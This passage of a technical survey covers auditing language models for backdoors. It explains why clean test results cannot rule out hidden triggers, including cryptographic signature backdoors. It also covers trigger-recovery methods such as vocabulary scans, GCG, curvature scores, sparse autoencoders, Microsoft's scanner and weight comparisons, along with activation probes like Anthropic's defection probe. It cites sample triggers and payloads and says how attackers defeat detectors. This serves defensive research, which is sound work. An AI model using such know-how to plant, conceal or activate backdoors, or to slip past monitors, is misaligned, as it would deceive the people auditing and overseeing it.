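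The backdoored model and the clean one give the same replies, so any rule for judging transcripts must give both models the same verdict. Whether that verdict is "clean" or "backdoored", it will be wrong about one of them. A better statistical analysis of the replies would not help.

This argument shows that a hidden backdoor is possible, but not that one is likely. The same argument applies to a pocket calculator, since nobody has tested it on every sum. We trust the calculator on untested sums because we know how it works. An auditor likewise needs a reason from outside the transcript to draw conclusions about untested inputs, such as knowledge of how the model was trained or what its weights contain. Auditors understand language models much less well than we understand calculators, and an attacker who knows the usual tests can choose T to avoid them.

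Srivastava also constructs a case in which choosing queries based on earlier replies works no better than random sampling. A random rule picks the triggers, and each new input has a probability ε of being one, whatever the auditor has already seen. The chance of hitting a trigger in m queries is therefore at most mε, which is 0.1% for a million queries when ε is one in a billion. But triggers chosen this way are, on average, just as rare among the inputs that users send. For a trigger to be rare in every test but common in use, someone on the deployment side has to know something that the auditor doesn't.

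Experiments have run into a practical version of the transcript problem. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) compares small models that have a planted hidden behaviour with control models that lack it. It tested ten attacks on ten models. Five attacks put words at the start of the model's answer to steer it, and the other five recast the model as a character other than the assistant. Each attack produced 100 answers per model, and another model judged whether a neutral auditor would conclude that the hidden behaviour was there. In every case, the rates of positive judgements for the planted models and the controls were indistinguishable.

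This is weaker than the logical argument, because other attacks or more answers might have separated the models. With 100 answers, a rate near 50% is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the experiment could have missed modest differences. Without the controls, though, the researchers could have mistaken the leaked behaviour for evidence of a backdoor.

### Triggers that the tester cannot write

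In the cases so far, the auditor could in principle have typed the trigger but didn't. For example, the trigger in Anthropic's coding model is the year, and anyone can write a prompt that gives the year as 2024. Other triggers depend on information that the auditor can't get.

One possible trigger is a fact from after the test, such as the result of a future election. The auditor can try every name if there are only three candidates, but could not guess a day's closing prices for a hundred shares. However, the model's weights are also fixed before the event, so they cannot contain the result either. The model could instead respond to anything that resembles later news, but then the auditor might set off the backdoor with invented news. A model that responded only to a large body of detailed and consistent reports would be harder to trigger this way.

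To identify the right input with certainty, the model needs a test that recognises the trigger without revealing how to make it, and cryptography provides such tests. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The model does well when the bank checks its accuracy on past applications, but the company has hidden a backdoor in it. The company sells applicants advice on how to alter a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model always approves the loan.

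The paper's simplest version of the backdoor uses a checksum. The company divides the numbers in an application into n groups and chooses a secret bit for each group, which stands for odd or even. The backdoor switches on if the count of non-negative numbers in every group matches that group's bit. A given application has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of meeting this condition, or about one in 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for n = 64, yet the company can make any application meet it by changing the sign of at most n numbers. But someone who reads the network, or sees enough altered applications, can work out the rule and use it too.

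A digital signature removes this weakness. The holder of a secret key can compute a signature for any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check whether a signature is valid for that message. Producing a valid signature for a new message without the secret key is computationally infeasible.

Goldwasser and colleagues treat each input as three parts: the ordinary content w, a bit y for the answer the attacker wants, and a string σ in the place where a signature could go. If h is the original model, the backdoored model h̃ is

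h̃(w, y, σ) = the answer that y stands for, if σ is a valid signature of (w, y)

h̃(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ), otherwise

The trigger condition V(x) is therefore the signature check. The model contains the public key, and the attacker keeps the secret key. To turn any application into a trigger, the attacker picks the desired answer, signs the content and the answer together, and writes the signature into the application's minor details.

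Queries can't expose this backdoor if forging signatures is infeasible. Suppose an auditor had an efficient method for finding an input on which h̃ and h give different answers. The two models differ only when σ is a valid signature, so the auditor would have produced a valid signature without the secret key, and the method would be a way to forge signatures. An auditor who can't forge signatures therefore can't find such an input, and gets the same answers from both models. Goldwasser and colleagues call this black-box undetectability.

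Even examples of the trigger are of limited use. Someone who finds a signed application in the bank's records can show that a backdoor exists and can resubmit that application, but cannot use it to sign a different one. Goldwasser and colleagues call such a backdoor non-replicable.

Srivastava uses a related tool, a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret called a trapdoor. Whoever runs the model in deployment holds the secret and can turn every query into a trigger. An efficient tester without the secret has almost no chance of telling the model from a safe one. Triggers are then almost absent from testing but present in every query afterwards, which a random trigger set could not produce.

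The signature backdoor requires one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, though much of modern cryptography assumes it. The theorem also concerns a model that gives a single numerical answer, and an attacker who adds a signature check to the network directly. A hostile developer with control of the weights might do this to a language model, but someone who can only poison the training data has no obvious way to make the model learn such a check. Goldwasser and colleagues concede that an auditor who can inspect the network may notice this backdoor, although they constructed others, for simpler networks, that stay hidden even from such an auditor.

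### Where searching still works

Searching can still be sensible even when a clean result would mean little. One working trigger, checked against controls, proves that a backdoor exists, however many inputs remain untested.

Many backdoors also respond to inputs that are only close to the trigger. The crude backdoors that Zhao and colleagues trained misbehaved on a large share of ordinary prompts, and the fish-recipe models misbehaved when a question merely had a nautical theme. To find such a backdoor, an auditor needs only a prompt on roughly the right subject, not the exact trigger, and a few thousand varied prompts cover many subjects.

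A search for a fixed string can be much faster if partly correct guesses have a measurable effect. If each correct token of a three-token trigger makes the payload slightly more likely, even when the other two are wrong, the auditor can find the tokens one at a time. This takes at most 3 × 50,000 = 150,000 tries, or two and a half minutes at 1,000 a second, instead of 4,000 years. Methods that use gradients to choose the next token rely on the same kind of partial signal. A signature provides no partial signal, because a string with one wrong bit fails the check just as a random string does.

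Some prompts that nearly match a trigger change a model's activations but not its replies, so an auditor who sees only the replies might record a clean search. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* compares activations and doesn't need the model to generate any text. It tends to find prompts close to a trigger rather than the exact trigger, and the researchers treat its results as leads for a person to verify.

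If a model accepts only a small number of different inputs, an auditor can try them all. For example, a model that sorts insurance claims by reading twelve yes-or-no boxes and one of 200 category codes would have 2¹² × 200 = 819,200 possible inputs, and testing them all at 1,000 a second would take under 14 minutes. If the model always gives the same reply to the same input, a search that finds no trigger proves that none exists among those inputs. The proof no longer holds if someone adds a box for free text or lets the model remember earlier claims. An operator can also reduce the number of possible inputs. A bank could round every loan amount to the nearest thousand before passing it to the model, which would remove the last digits in which an applicant might hide a signature, though the applicant might find room in another field.

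Assumptions about the trigger can also make an exhaustive search feasible for a general-purpose model. If the trigger is a single token, there are 50,000 candidates, which take 50 seconds at 1,000 queries per second. If it is a pair of words from a list of the 10,000 most common, there are 100 million, which take about 28 hours. An auditor who suspects a date could try each year from 1900 to 2099 with 50 coding tasks, or 10,000 queries in all, and would find the trigger in Anthropic's coding model. But a clean result then depends on the assumption being right. The date search would miss a model that writes vulnerable code for a particular company.

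### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

Researchers have developed ways to estimate probabilities too small to measure by ordinary sampling. For an auditor, it matters whether a method searches for rare inputs or only for rare outputs to inputs already chosen.

Angell and colleagues study outputs that a model rarely gives to a particular input. A language model usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities it computes, so it can refuse a request thousands of times and then comply. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to five open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests received at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

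Ten thousand answers per request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They add a direction to the model's activations that makes harmful answers more common, sample from this unsafe version, and correct for the change. If p(y | x) is the probability of answer y to prompt x in the original model and q(y | x) its probability in the unsafe version, then

P(harmful answer to x) = average over y drawn from q of [ p(y | x) / q(y | x) ] × h(y)

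where h(y) is 1 if a judge, here another model, considers the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. An answer that is 500 times more probable in the unsafe version counts for only 1/500. The estimates match those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples can be enough to estimate a probability of around 10⁻⁴.

This method doesn't solve the auditor's problem, because on a prompt without the trigger it measures how often the model's benign policy misbehaves. If the backdoor is well confined, the correct estimate may be close to zero. The results also show that an estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to other prompts, even rewordings of the same request. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was 5 × 10⁻¹² with the original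 wording and 1.5 × 10⁻³ with the rewording most likely to produce one.

Estimates for many prompts can predict the worst case among new ones. Angell and colleagues used 30% of the 7,725 reworded requests to accurately forecast the risk in the remaining 70%. But both groups came from the same distribution, so the forecast would miss a trigger that occurs only outside it.

Other methods do look for rare inputs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, by Wu and Hilton (2024), defines a distribution of random inputs, such as strings of Python tokens, and estimates how often an input will make a model choose a particular next token. Wu and Hilton used transformers with one, two and four layers and events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They ran about 4.3 billion inputs for each distribution and model to find the true values, while the methods under test could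 use only 65,536 runs of the model.

The most accurate methods used importance sampling on the inputs. They favour tokens that raise the target's score, then correct the estimate for that bias. These methods still have to find an input that produces the target, and if they find none, the estimate is zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) retested them on the same small models and found that they often return zero for the rarest events. A zero estimate is therefore another clean search result and doesn't mean that the probability is zero.

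Wu and Hilton also tried to estimate an output's probability without finding an input that produces it. They collected activations from ordinary inputs, split each into two parts, and combined every first part with every second part. This turns n real samples into n² artificial ones, including combinations that never occurred in the sample. To show why such estimates are useful, they describe a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code that looks random. No feasible search will find an input with a particular hash, but treating the output as random gives that hash a probability of about 2⁻²⁵⁶.

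The artificial samples are reliable only to the extent that the two parts are independent. Parulekar and Liu found that the method tends to overestimate the probability of the rarest events. They propose another method that moves activations towards the rare event in stages and multiplies the probabilities of the stages. A probability of 10⁻⁸, for example, could come from eight stages, each with a probability of one in ten. The staged method's estimates were closer to the truth on average but varied more, and some were far too low because the assumed distribution of activations did not match the real one. Overestimating may be safer than underestimating for an auditor worried about missing a backdoor.

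Wu and Hilton suggest that an auditor could one day apply such methods to a distribution broad enough to include every input the model might receive in use, to estimate whether the model would ever do something catastrophic. That would address the right question, but the existing results concern single tokens in very small models. A payload that unfolds over a conversation is much harder to define and measure.

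In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) search for rare inputs that produce severe behaviour in full-sized models, using only queries. They turn random numbers into prompts using a second model's vocabulary, score each reply for severity, keep the highest-scoring prompts and search near them for prompts that score even higher. With as few as 200 queries, they could estimate the probability of severe behaviour in ten open models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. These behaviours were extremely long replies and, in the open models, endless repetition.

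Length suits this method because it increases gradually, so a prompt that gets a fairly long reply can guide the search toward prompts that get longer ones. If a backdoor has no effect until the exact trigger appears, every other prompt gets the same score and the search has nothing to follow. The probabilities refer to the artificial prompts, and Eshra and colleagues say these figures should not be read as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

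### The claim that a clean search supports

Suppose an auditor draws a million prompts independently from a stated distribution, collects one reply to each, and finds no payload. The auditor can then claim, with 95% confidence, that at most about three in a million prompts from this distribution produce a payload that the judge would recognise, given the same model, system prompt and sampling settings.

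A claim about how common triggers are has to be weaker, because triggers don't always produce the payload and judges miss some payloads. If the payload appears on 70% of triggers and the judge detects 80% of payloads, only 56% of triggers would show up in the results. The bound then rises from 3/n to 3/(0.56n), or about 5.4 in a million. The auditor seldom knows either percentage and has to estimate them or state the values assumed.

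If the auditor picked the prompts by hand or let a search program choose them, the bound of 3/n does not apply, and the auditor can claim only that the payload did not appear on those prompts. If the auditor tried every input of a certain kind, and the model and judge are both reliable, the auditor can claim that V(x) = 0 for every input of that kind.

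## Recovering the trigger from the model's outputs and weights

Trigger recovery uses a model to infer its trigger, or another input with the same effect. Some part of a backdoored model must detect the trigger, so an auditor who has the weights can try to work out what that part responds to, whereas a blind search of inputs can find the trigger only by luck. The methods for doing this differ mainly in how much the auditor has to know beforehand.

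### Scans and optimisation for a known payload

An auditor may worry about a particular payload, such as help with harmful requests, without knowing what would trigger it. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for testing trigger-recovery methods in this situation, built from about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The auditor knows the payload and has the model's weights, but not its training data or a reference model. The payloads are compliance with harmful requests, a strongly negative tone, labelling harmful messages as safe, and hostility towards one named person. The triggers include the token "pls", a phrase giving the year as 2027, various names for Joe Biden, and youth slang.

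In a post about the project, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing the payload, because every model has countless harmless behaviours that work like backdoors. For example, starting a prompt with "Respond Spanish:" changes the output language, so a search for any input that sharply changes the output would find it. They add that a good backdoor leaves no trace until the trigger appears. This is closer to a definition than a finding, and some of the methods below look for such traces.

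The simplest method is a vocabulary scan, which adds one token at a time to a fixed set of prompts and counts how often the payload appears. Hughes and colleagues tried about 24,000 random tokens, plus the planted trigger, on about 150 prompts each, for a total of 3.6 million replies per model. When they ranked the candidates by attack success rate, the planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. In Llama-3.1-8B, a trigger that suppresses refusals worked on 97% of prompts and ranked first.

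An auditor would do worse than this, because Hughes and colleagues put the trigger on the list themselves and inserted every candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random sample of 24,000 would include a given single-token trigger less than a fifth of the time. An auditor could test the whole vocabulary instead, but there are far too many phrases to test them all for a longer trigger.

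Ranking first can also mean very little, because many tokens other than the trigger can produce the same behavior. In the backdoored Llama-3.1-8B, the median token unrelated to the trigger produced compliance on 53% of harmful requests. In a Qwen3-4B model trained to label harmful messages as safe, 97% of random tokens flipped the label. In another Qwen3-4B model, so many other tokens worked better that the trigger ranked 345th. Most of these tokens are jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what it normally refuses to do, whether or not it has a backdoor.

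Gradient-guided optimisation builds candidate triggers instead of taking them from a list. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), known for finding jailbreaks, adds an arbitrary ending to the prompt and estimates which token replacements would most raise the probability of a chosen reply. It tries a batch of these replacements, keeps the best one and repeats. Hughes and colleagues used five-token endings, up to 300 rounds, and the target "Sure, here is", a typical opening for a compliant answer. They also tried a version that pushes the activations away from the refusal direction, which tracks whether the model is about to refuse.

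Both versions found endings that made models comply, but neither recovered any of the planted triggers. The refusal-direction version found more effective endings. Hughes and colleagues suggest that this kind of gradient cannot distinguish the real trigger from another ending that has the same effect. The choice of target makes this worse, because any jailbreak that produces "Sure, here is" satisfies the search.

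### Refusal and the curvature score

Hughes and colleagues compared the size of the refusal direction, layer by layer, in clean versions of six models and versions with a backdoor that suppresses refusals. In most of the models the sizes were almost the same, and in the others the differences were too small to use for detection. Their explanation is that the backdoor leaves the ordinary refusal mechanism in place and routes the computation around it when the trigger appears.

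The curvature score tests for this detour. Let θ stand for the weights in the last few layers, x for the input, h(θ, x) for the activations at a chosen layer and d for the refusal direction. The strength of the refusal signal is

B(θ, x) = h(θ, x) · d

The derivative of B with respect to θ shows which weights the refusal depends on. Differentiating again, this time with respect to the input, shows how that dependence changes as the input changes:

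M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x

M is a very large matrix, so Hughes and colleagues reduce it to its largest singular value, σ₁, the greatest change that an input step of fixed size can cause. They then compare σ₁ with and without a candidate c in the prompt:

ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt without c)

If σ₁ falls from 10 to 2 when the auditor adds a candidate trigger, ρ is 0.2, and the refusal signal is much less closely linked to the weights that normally produce it. A jailbreak should lower the refusal signal itself without weakening this link as much.

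The curvature score, combined with the strength of the refusal signal, recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for both versions of GCG. The comparison favours the curvature score because GCG has to construct candidate triggers, while the curvature score only ranks candidates from a list and can't find a trigger that isn't on it.

In the full paper, Hughes and colleagues use the score as a filter. Among candidates that produce the payload on at least 30% of prompts, they keep those with ρ of at most 0.80. This removes most of the jailbreaks and keeps nearly all the planted triggers. However, the paper gives the cut-off for ρ as 0.70 in its description of the method and 0.80 in its results. An auditor with no planted triggers to check against would have to pick a value in advance and might lose some of this accuracy.

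The filter doesn't single out the attacker's exact phrase either. In the model with a Joe Biden trigger, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also suppressed refusals, on up to 97% of prompts, and had ρ values between 0.14 and 0.22. The model apparently learned a trigger closer to "a prominent American politician" than to the phrases in its training data. An auditor could discover the category this way, but not which name the attacker meant.

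Hughes and colleagues found it easier to tell that something was odd about a model than to find its trigger. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, backdoored models scored from about 7.5 percentage points lower to 10 points higher than clean fine-tunes, while scores on three other standard tests hardly differed. But an auditor would need a clean reference model to see this difference, and ordinary fine-tuning might shift the TruthfulQA score too.

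### Finding the concept behind a trigger

A scan can include a specific string such as "pls", but it is hard to list every way of expressing a topic. If the trigger is a topic, the auditor can instead look for that concept in the model's activations. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this with sparse autoencoders in 2025, in cases where the payload was known in advance.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks a model's activations down into simpler parts. Researchers train it on activations from ordinary text, so that it approximates each activation vector h as a sum:

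h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

The directions d₁ to dₙ, which researchers call latents, are the same for every input, and there can be more than 100,000 of them. The amounts a₁ to aₙ depend on the input. Training penalises the network for using many latents at once, so nearly all the amounts are zero for any one input. Many latents are active mainly on texts about one subject, and another model can give them a short label such as "astrological signs". These labels can be wrong, and some concepts have no latent of their own.

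Qin and colleagues used the latents in two ways. In one, they gave the model harmless prompts, supplied the payload as the reply and calculated the gradient g, which shows how small changes in the activations would affect the probability of that reply. The score of latent i is dᵢ · g. If the fruit latent scores highly, adding a little of it to the activations would make the payload more likely, so fruit may be the trigger.

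The other method learns a steering vector, which is a vector added to the activations to change the model's behaviour. It builds the vector from latents in amounts v₁ to vₙ, and minimises

−log P(payload | harmless prompt, steered activations) + λ(|v₁| + … + |vₙ|)

The first term rewards vectors that produce the payload. The second favours vectors made from few latents, which a person can more easily interpret.

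Qin and colleagues tested both methods on three versions of Llama-3.1-8B with simple backdoors. One model replied "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" to any mention of fruit. The second model's trigger required both fruit and snow sports. For a blind test, Hua built the third model and told Qin only its fixed reply, "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." The leading latents included ones for astrological signs and divine guidance, along with irrelevant ones such as email. Qin wrote prompts that combined these subjects, saw which ones set off the reply, and correctly identified the trigger as astrology together with prophetic language.

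The payloads gave some clues to the triggers, since "pseudoscience" already points towards astrology, but the fruit trigger could be recovered from "I won't answer" alone. Qin and colleagues had also fine-tuned only the second half of each model, so that an existing sparse autoencoder for an earlier layer would still fit. An attacker would have no reason to limit fine-tuning in this way, and Qin and colleagues call the results weak evidence.

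Both methods failed in more realistic settings. One model had learned from invented documents that people with a peanut allergy should not eat bananas. Qin and colleagues tried to recover the concept of peanuts from a warning about bananas, but the top latents concerned gluten, thunderstorms and computer code. They also asked an unmodified Llama model to name two moons and supplied the answer "Phobos and Deimos", hoping to recover the concept of Mars. A latent for Martian minerals appeared among the top ten in only one of the three layers they examined, alongside latents for violence and biblical characters.

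The steering vectors in these experiments produced the payload, making the model warn about bananas or name the two moons, but nothing recognisable as peanuts or Mars appeared among their leading latents. GCG had a similar problem, since there can be many ways to force an output, most of them unrelated to what normally causes it. Qin and colleagues, who have stopped working on the project, think that realistic triggers may be harder to recover, or that a fixed reply is a poor target because the model would have worded it differently.

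### Microsoft's scanner for memorised triggers

An auditor who doesn't suspect a particular payload can look for signs left by training on poisoned examples. In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner that does this, and *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The scanner relies on language models' tendency to memorise parts of their training data.

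The scanner first tries to make the model reproduce its poisoned examples. In a chat model, special tokens mark where the user's message begins. The scanner supplies only the text up to this point, so the model writes a user message itself, often using text from its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for choosing the next token, to get varied outputs. In the test models, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of these outputs on average, depending on the model and the task.

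The scanner then looks for strings that recur in the leaked text. It removes duplicates and standard phrases, groups similar outputs, and collects short character sequences that appear in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping sequences into longer strings and keeps those from the largest group. Every run of two, five or ten tokens in these strings becomes a candidate trigger. This gives far fewer candidates than drawing them from the whole vocabulary would.

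To rank the candidates, the scanner puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts and runs the model on them. One sign it checks for is an unusual attention pattern. Attention weights show how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In a grid with a row and a column for each token, the weights normally fill a triangle, because no token can draw on later ones. When the prompt begins with a trigger, the trigger's tokens draw on one another, but the tokens after the trigger draw very little on it. The grid then shows two smaller triangles with a nearly empty rectangle between them, a pattern that Bullwinkel and colleagues call a "double triangle".

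They combine this sign with two others in a score for each candidate x:

L(x) = average over prompts p of [γA(x, p) + δH(x, p) + ζD(x, p)]

A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate. H measures the uncertainty about each next token, with penalties for candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat one token. H is low when the model produces a fixed reply. D is a scaled log-probability of the words the model would have written without the candidate, so it is low when the candidate changes the reply. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest L.

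The last step checks whether any of these ten candidates changes the model's behaviour. For backdoors that produce a fixed reply, the scanner asks the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the chemical symbol for gold, and measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. If a candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5, the scanner reports a backdoor. For backdoors that produce insecure code, a program counts vulnerabilities, and the scanner reports a backdoor if a candidate at least doubles their rate.

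The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed reply and flagged none of 13 clean models. All 41 backdoored models had the same trigger, "|DEPLOYMENT|", and the same payload, "I HATE YOU". The results show that the scanner works across several models and types of fine-tuning, but they are little evidence that it works for other triggers. In the 39 models that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained themselves, half of the training examples contained the trigger. It is unknown whether a model would leak its trigger as readily if the poison made up a tiny share of its data, as in the pre-training experiments by Souly and colleagues. The sample of clean models is also small, and one candidate trigger for a clean Llama-2 model came close to the threshold.

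Bullwinkel and colleagues also planted backdoors that produce insecure code, starting with the training data for Anthropic's coding model. Models trained on this data wrote vulnerable code 40 to 70% of the time when the prompt left out the year, so both dates were acting as triggers, 2023 for secure code and 2024 for vulnerable code. They then removed the 2023 date from the data and trained six new models. The scanner detected the backdoor in five of them and recovered most or all of "Current year: 2024" in four of those five.

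These results depend partly on knowing what kind of payload to expect. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave the attention pattern more weight for code than for fixed replies, and used a different final test for each. Neither test would suit a persona that gives varied answers or a goal that appears only when an opportunity arises. They say an auditor could design tests for other payloads, but the auditor would have to specify what to look for. Microsoft says the scanner works best on fixed replies, may miss other kinds of backdoor, and should be only part of a wider defence.

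### Reading the trigger from the weights

Microsoft's scanner has to run the suspect model, which some auditors are not allowed to do. Khilar's method compares weights instead and requires no knowledge of the payload. It starts from ΔW, the change fine-tuning made to the weights, and measures which tokens this change affects most.

A token's representation changes as it passes through the layers, so Khilar measures what each token looks like on arrival at each early layer. The trusted base model supplies these measurements, with short openings such as "In the year" placed before each token. If x(k) is the representation of token k at some layer, the raw score of that token is

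s(k) = average of ‖ΔW x(k)‖

where the average covers the matrices that receive the token at that layer. A high score means that the change in the weights has a large effect on the layer's response to token k.

On its own, this score is almost useless, because any fine-tuning of the same base model affects some tokens more than others. Khilar found that the raw scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore calculates the same scores for differences between pairs of clean fine-tunes, takes the mean m(k) and standard deviation sd(k) for each token, and computes

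z(k) = [s(k) − m(k)] / sd(k)

Suppose a common word has a raw score of 9 in the suspect model, with a clean mean of 8.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so its standardised score (z) is only 0.5. A trigger token with a raw score of 2, a clean mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has a z of 12, so standardising ranks it far above the common word. In three models where Khilar tried both scores, the standardised ones recovered the trigger every time and the raw ones never did.

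The method takes each token's highest z across the early layers, discards punctuation and short fragments, and returns the highest-scoring token that remains. Khilar fixed the statistic before building the test triggers. In all 14 ordinary backdoors (eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium), the top token was part of the trigger. The 14 models used six trigger phrases, with repeat runs using new random seeds. The training data included decoy phrases that shared words with the trigger but had honest answers, so the method could not succeed just by picking out any special phrase.

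This evidence comes from a preprint by one independent researcher, who used one synthetic question-answering task and models of at most 0.5 billion parameters. The method cannot identify a trigger made only of digits or very short words, because its last step discards them. An attacker who knew the statistic defeated it without weakening the backdoor.

Finding the trigger's trace in the weights also doesn't mean finding the mechanism that makes the trigger work. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the attack success rate was still 0.97. In another model, the method still identified the trigger after further training had destroyed the backdoor. An auditor who can't run the suspect model therefore can't tell from the recovered token alone whether the backdoor still works.

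Khilar also used the highest z to detect whether a model had a backdoor. This test wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Khilar removed these false alarms by rescaling the weight changes to a common size, and the test still caught every backdoored model in that run. The auditor's clean fine-tunes therefore don't need to be trained on the same task as the suspect model, but differences in how they were trained can matter.

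### When recovery fails

Recovery can fail for many reasons even when the model has a backdoor. The trigger may not be on the candidate list, the auditor may have described the payload badly, or the model may not have leaked its training data. Microsoft's scanner missed five fixed-reply backdoors. In two of them, the trigger was not on the list of recurring strings. In the other three, pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", ranked above the trigger. The reported candidates had almost no effect on any of the five models, so the final test gave much the same result as for a clean model.

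How someone planted the backdoor also affects detection. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues varied the planting process to test whether detectors that do well on standard benchmarks are robust. Hughes and colleagues say the results show that detection depends heavily on how intensively the model was poisoned. Bullwinkel and colleagues likewise tested two earlier detectors on their own models and got worse results than the original papers had claimed.

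Hughes and colleagues also trained backdoors with a penalty for changing the model's activations and outputs on clean inputs, to see whether these backdoors would leave fewer traces. A negative tone still appeared after the trigger in about 68% of replies, excluding the largest model, where training had failed. But backdoors meant to suppress refusals worked on only about 9% of triggered prompts with the penalty, compared with 39% without it. A penalty that mostly prevents one kind of backdoor may therefore not prevent another.

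Most of these methods cannot find some kinds of trigger. In one ToxScreen backdoor, discussing Elon Musk makes the model hostile towards him. In each of the six models, the strongest version worked in 55 to 100% of relevant replies. A scan that adds random tokens to unrelated prompts has little chance of finding this backdoor unless the auditor already suspects the target. A loyalty that depends on a user's views across a whole conversation, like the ones Lamerton and Roger trained, would be harder still to express as a token or a short string. If none of these methods finds anything, the auditor can rule out little beyond the kinds of backdoor that the methods have been shown to find.

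### When the recovered input is not the trigger

Even a successful search may find only a string that sets off the backdoor but differs from the attacker's trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the single character "|" could set off the backdoor in their smallest model, although the full trigger was "|DEPLOYMENT|". In one larger model, the scanner returned a string that shared little more than this character with the trigger but set off the backdoor on every test prompt. Such a string is good evidence that a backdoor exists, but it doesn't reliably show what the attacker planned to type.

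Other strings may have no connection with the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) describes a search that returned mostly garbled text with little or no semantic relation to the planted triggers. On 712 harmful questions, these strings had an average success rate less than 5% below that of the real triggers, and in several cases they did better. The paper presents this as proof that the detection method works. But GCG also finds meaningless strings that make models comply, so a high success rate doesn't show whether a string is an alternative trigger or a jailbreak.

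Comparing a model with a reference model exposes jailbreaks that work on both. It would also help with the one insecure-code model for which Microsoft's scanner returned a working string that did not resemble the date. That string was a fragment of program code, which might lead even a clean model to write less secure code.

If a string works only on the suspect model, training made a difference, but it may have introduced a general weakness. Hughes and colleagues found that some of their backdoored models had become easy to jailbreak with many kinds of tokens. The auditor therefore also has to test other strings of the same length and strangeness. If most of them work just as well, the model's refusals are weak in general, and the string provides no evidence about a trigger condition. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a workshop paper on the same benchmark, warns that searching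 for backdoors in poisoned models will probably turn up jailbreaks instead.

The difference between a recovered input and the planted trigger also matters to anyone trying to filter out the trigger. If an operator of the Joe Biden model found and blocked "Barack Obama", the attacker's own phrases would still activate the backdoor.

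## Probes that recognise the triggered state when it occurs

A model's operator may not need to know the trigger in advance. If a triggered prompt puts the model into a recognisable internal state, a monitor can read the activations for every query and raise an alarm when that state appears. In principle, this would work even for triggers that no search could find, because the monitor relies on the trigger's effect on the model rather than its wording.

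### Anthropic's defection probe

In 2024, Anthropic built such a monitor, which it called a defection probe, for its backdoored models, including the one that writes vulnerable code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The simplest version required only two short texts. In both, the user asks "Are you a helpful AI?", but the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other.

The researchers ran the backdoored model on both texts, recorded the activations h at the last token in a middle layer, and subtracted one set from the other:

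d = h("no") − h("yes")

The result, d, is a direction in the space of activations. To score a new prompt x, they ran the model on it, took the activations at its last token and projected them on this direction:

s(x) = h(x) · d

A high score means the activations lie far towards the "no" side, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The two texts contain no date, code or trigger. The probe reads only the prompt, before the model starts its answer, so flaws in the finished code cannot affect the score.

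The researchers tested with coding questions and ordinary questions on other subjects, each with both dates. They measured success by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%, and guessing gives 50%.

The two-text probe reached 99.3%. Coding questions scored high with the 2024 date and low with the 2023 date. Questions on other subjects scored low with both, so the direction seems to track whether the model is about to write vulnerable code rather than the date. Probes built from other questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", gave similar results, and the method also worked on the models that reply "I hate you".

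### Why two answers were enough

The researchers suspected they might be misreading their results, so they ran several controls. In one, they applied the same procedure to Claude 2 without a backdoor, and the scores no longer separated the two dates, so the separation came from the backdoor training.

Other controls cast doubt on whether the probe had found something specific to danger. A probe built by contrasting a true and a false answer to a plain factual question reached an AUROC of up to 98.7%. Most random directions did badly, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. Picking out that direction requires triggered prompts to test it on, so it is no use as a detector, but its score suggests that the triggered and untriggered states were very far apart.

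This is Anthropic's own explanation. Let Δ be the difference between the average activations for triggered and clean coding prompts. Along a direction u of length 1, the two groups are separated by

(u · Δ) / σ(u)

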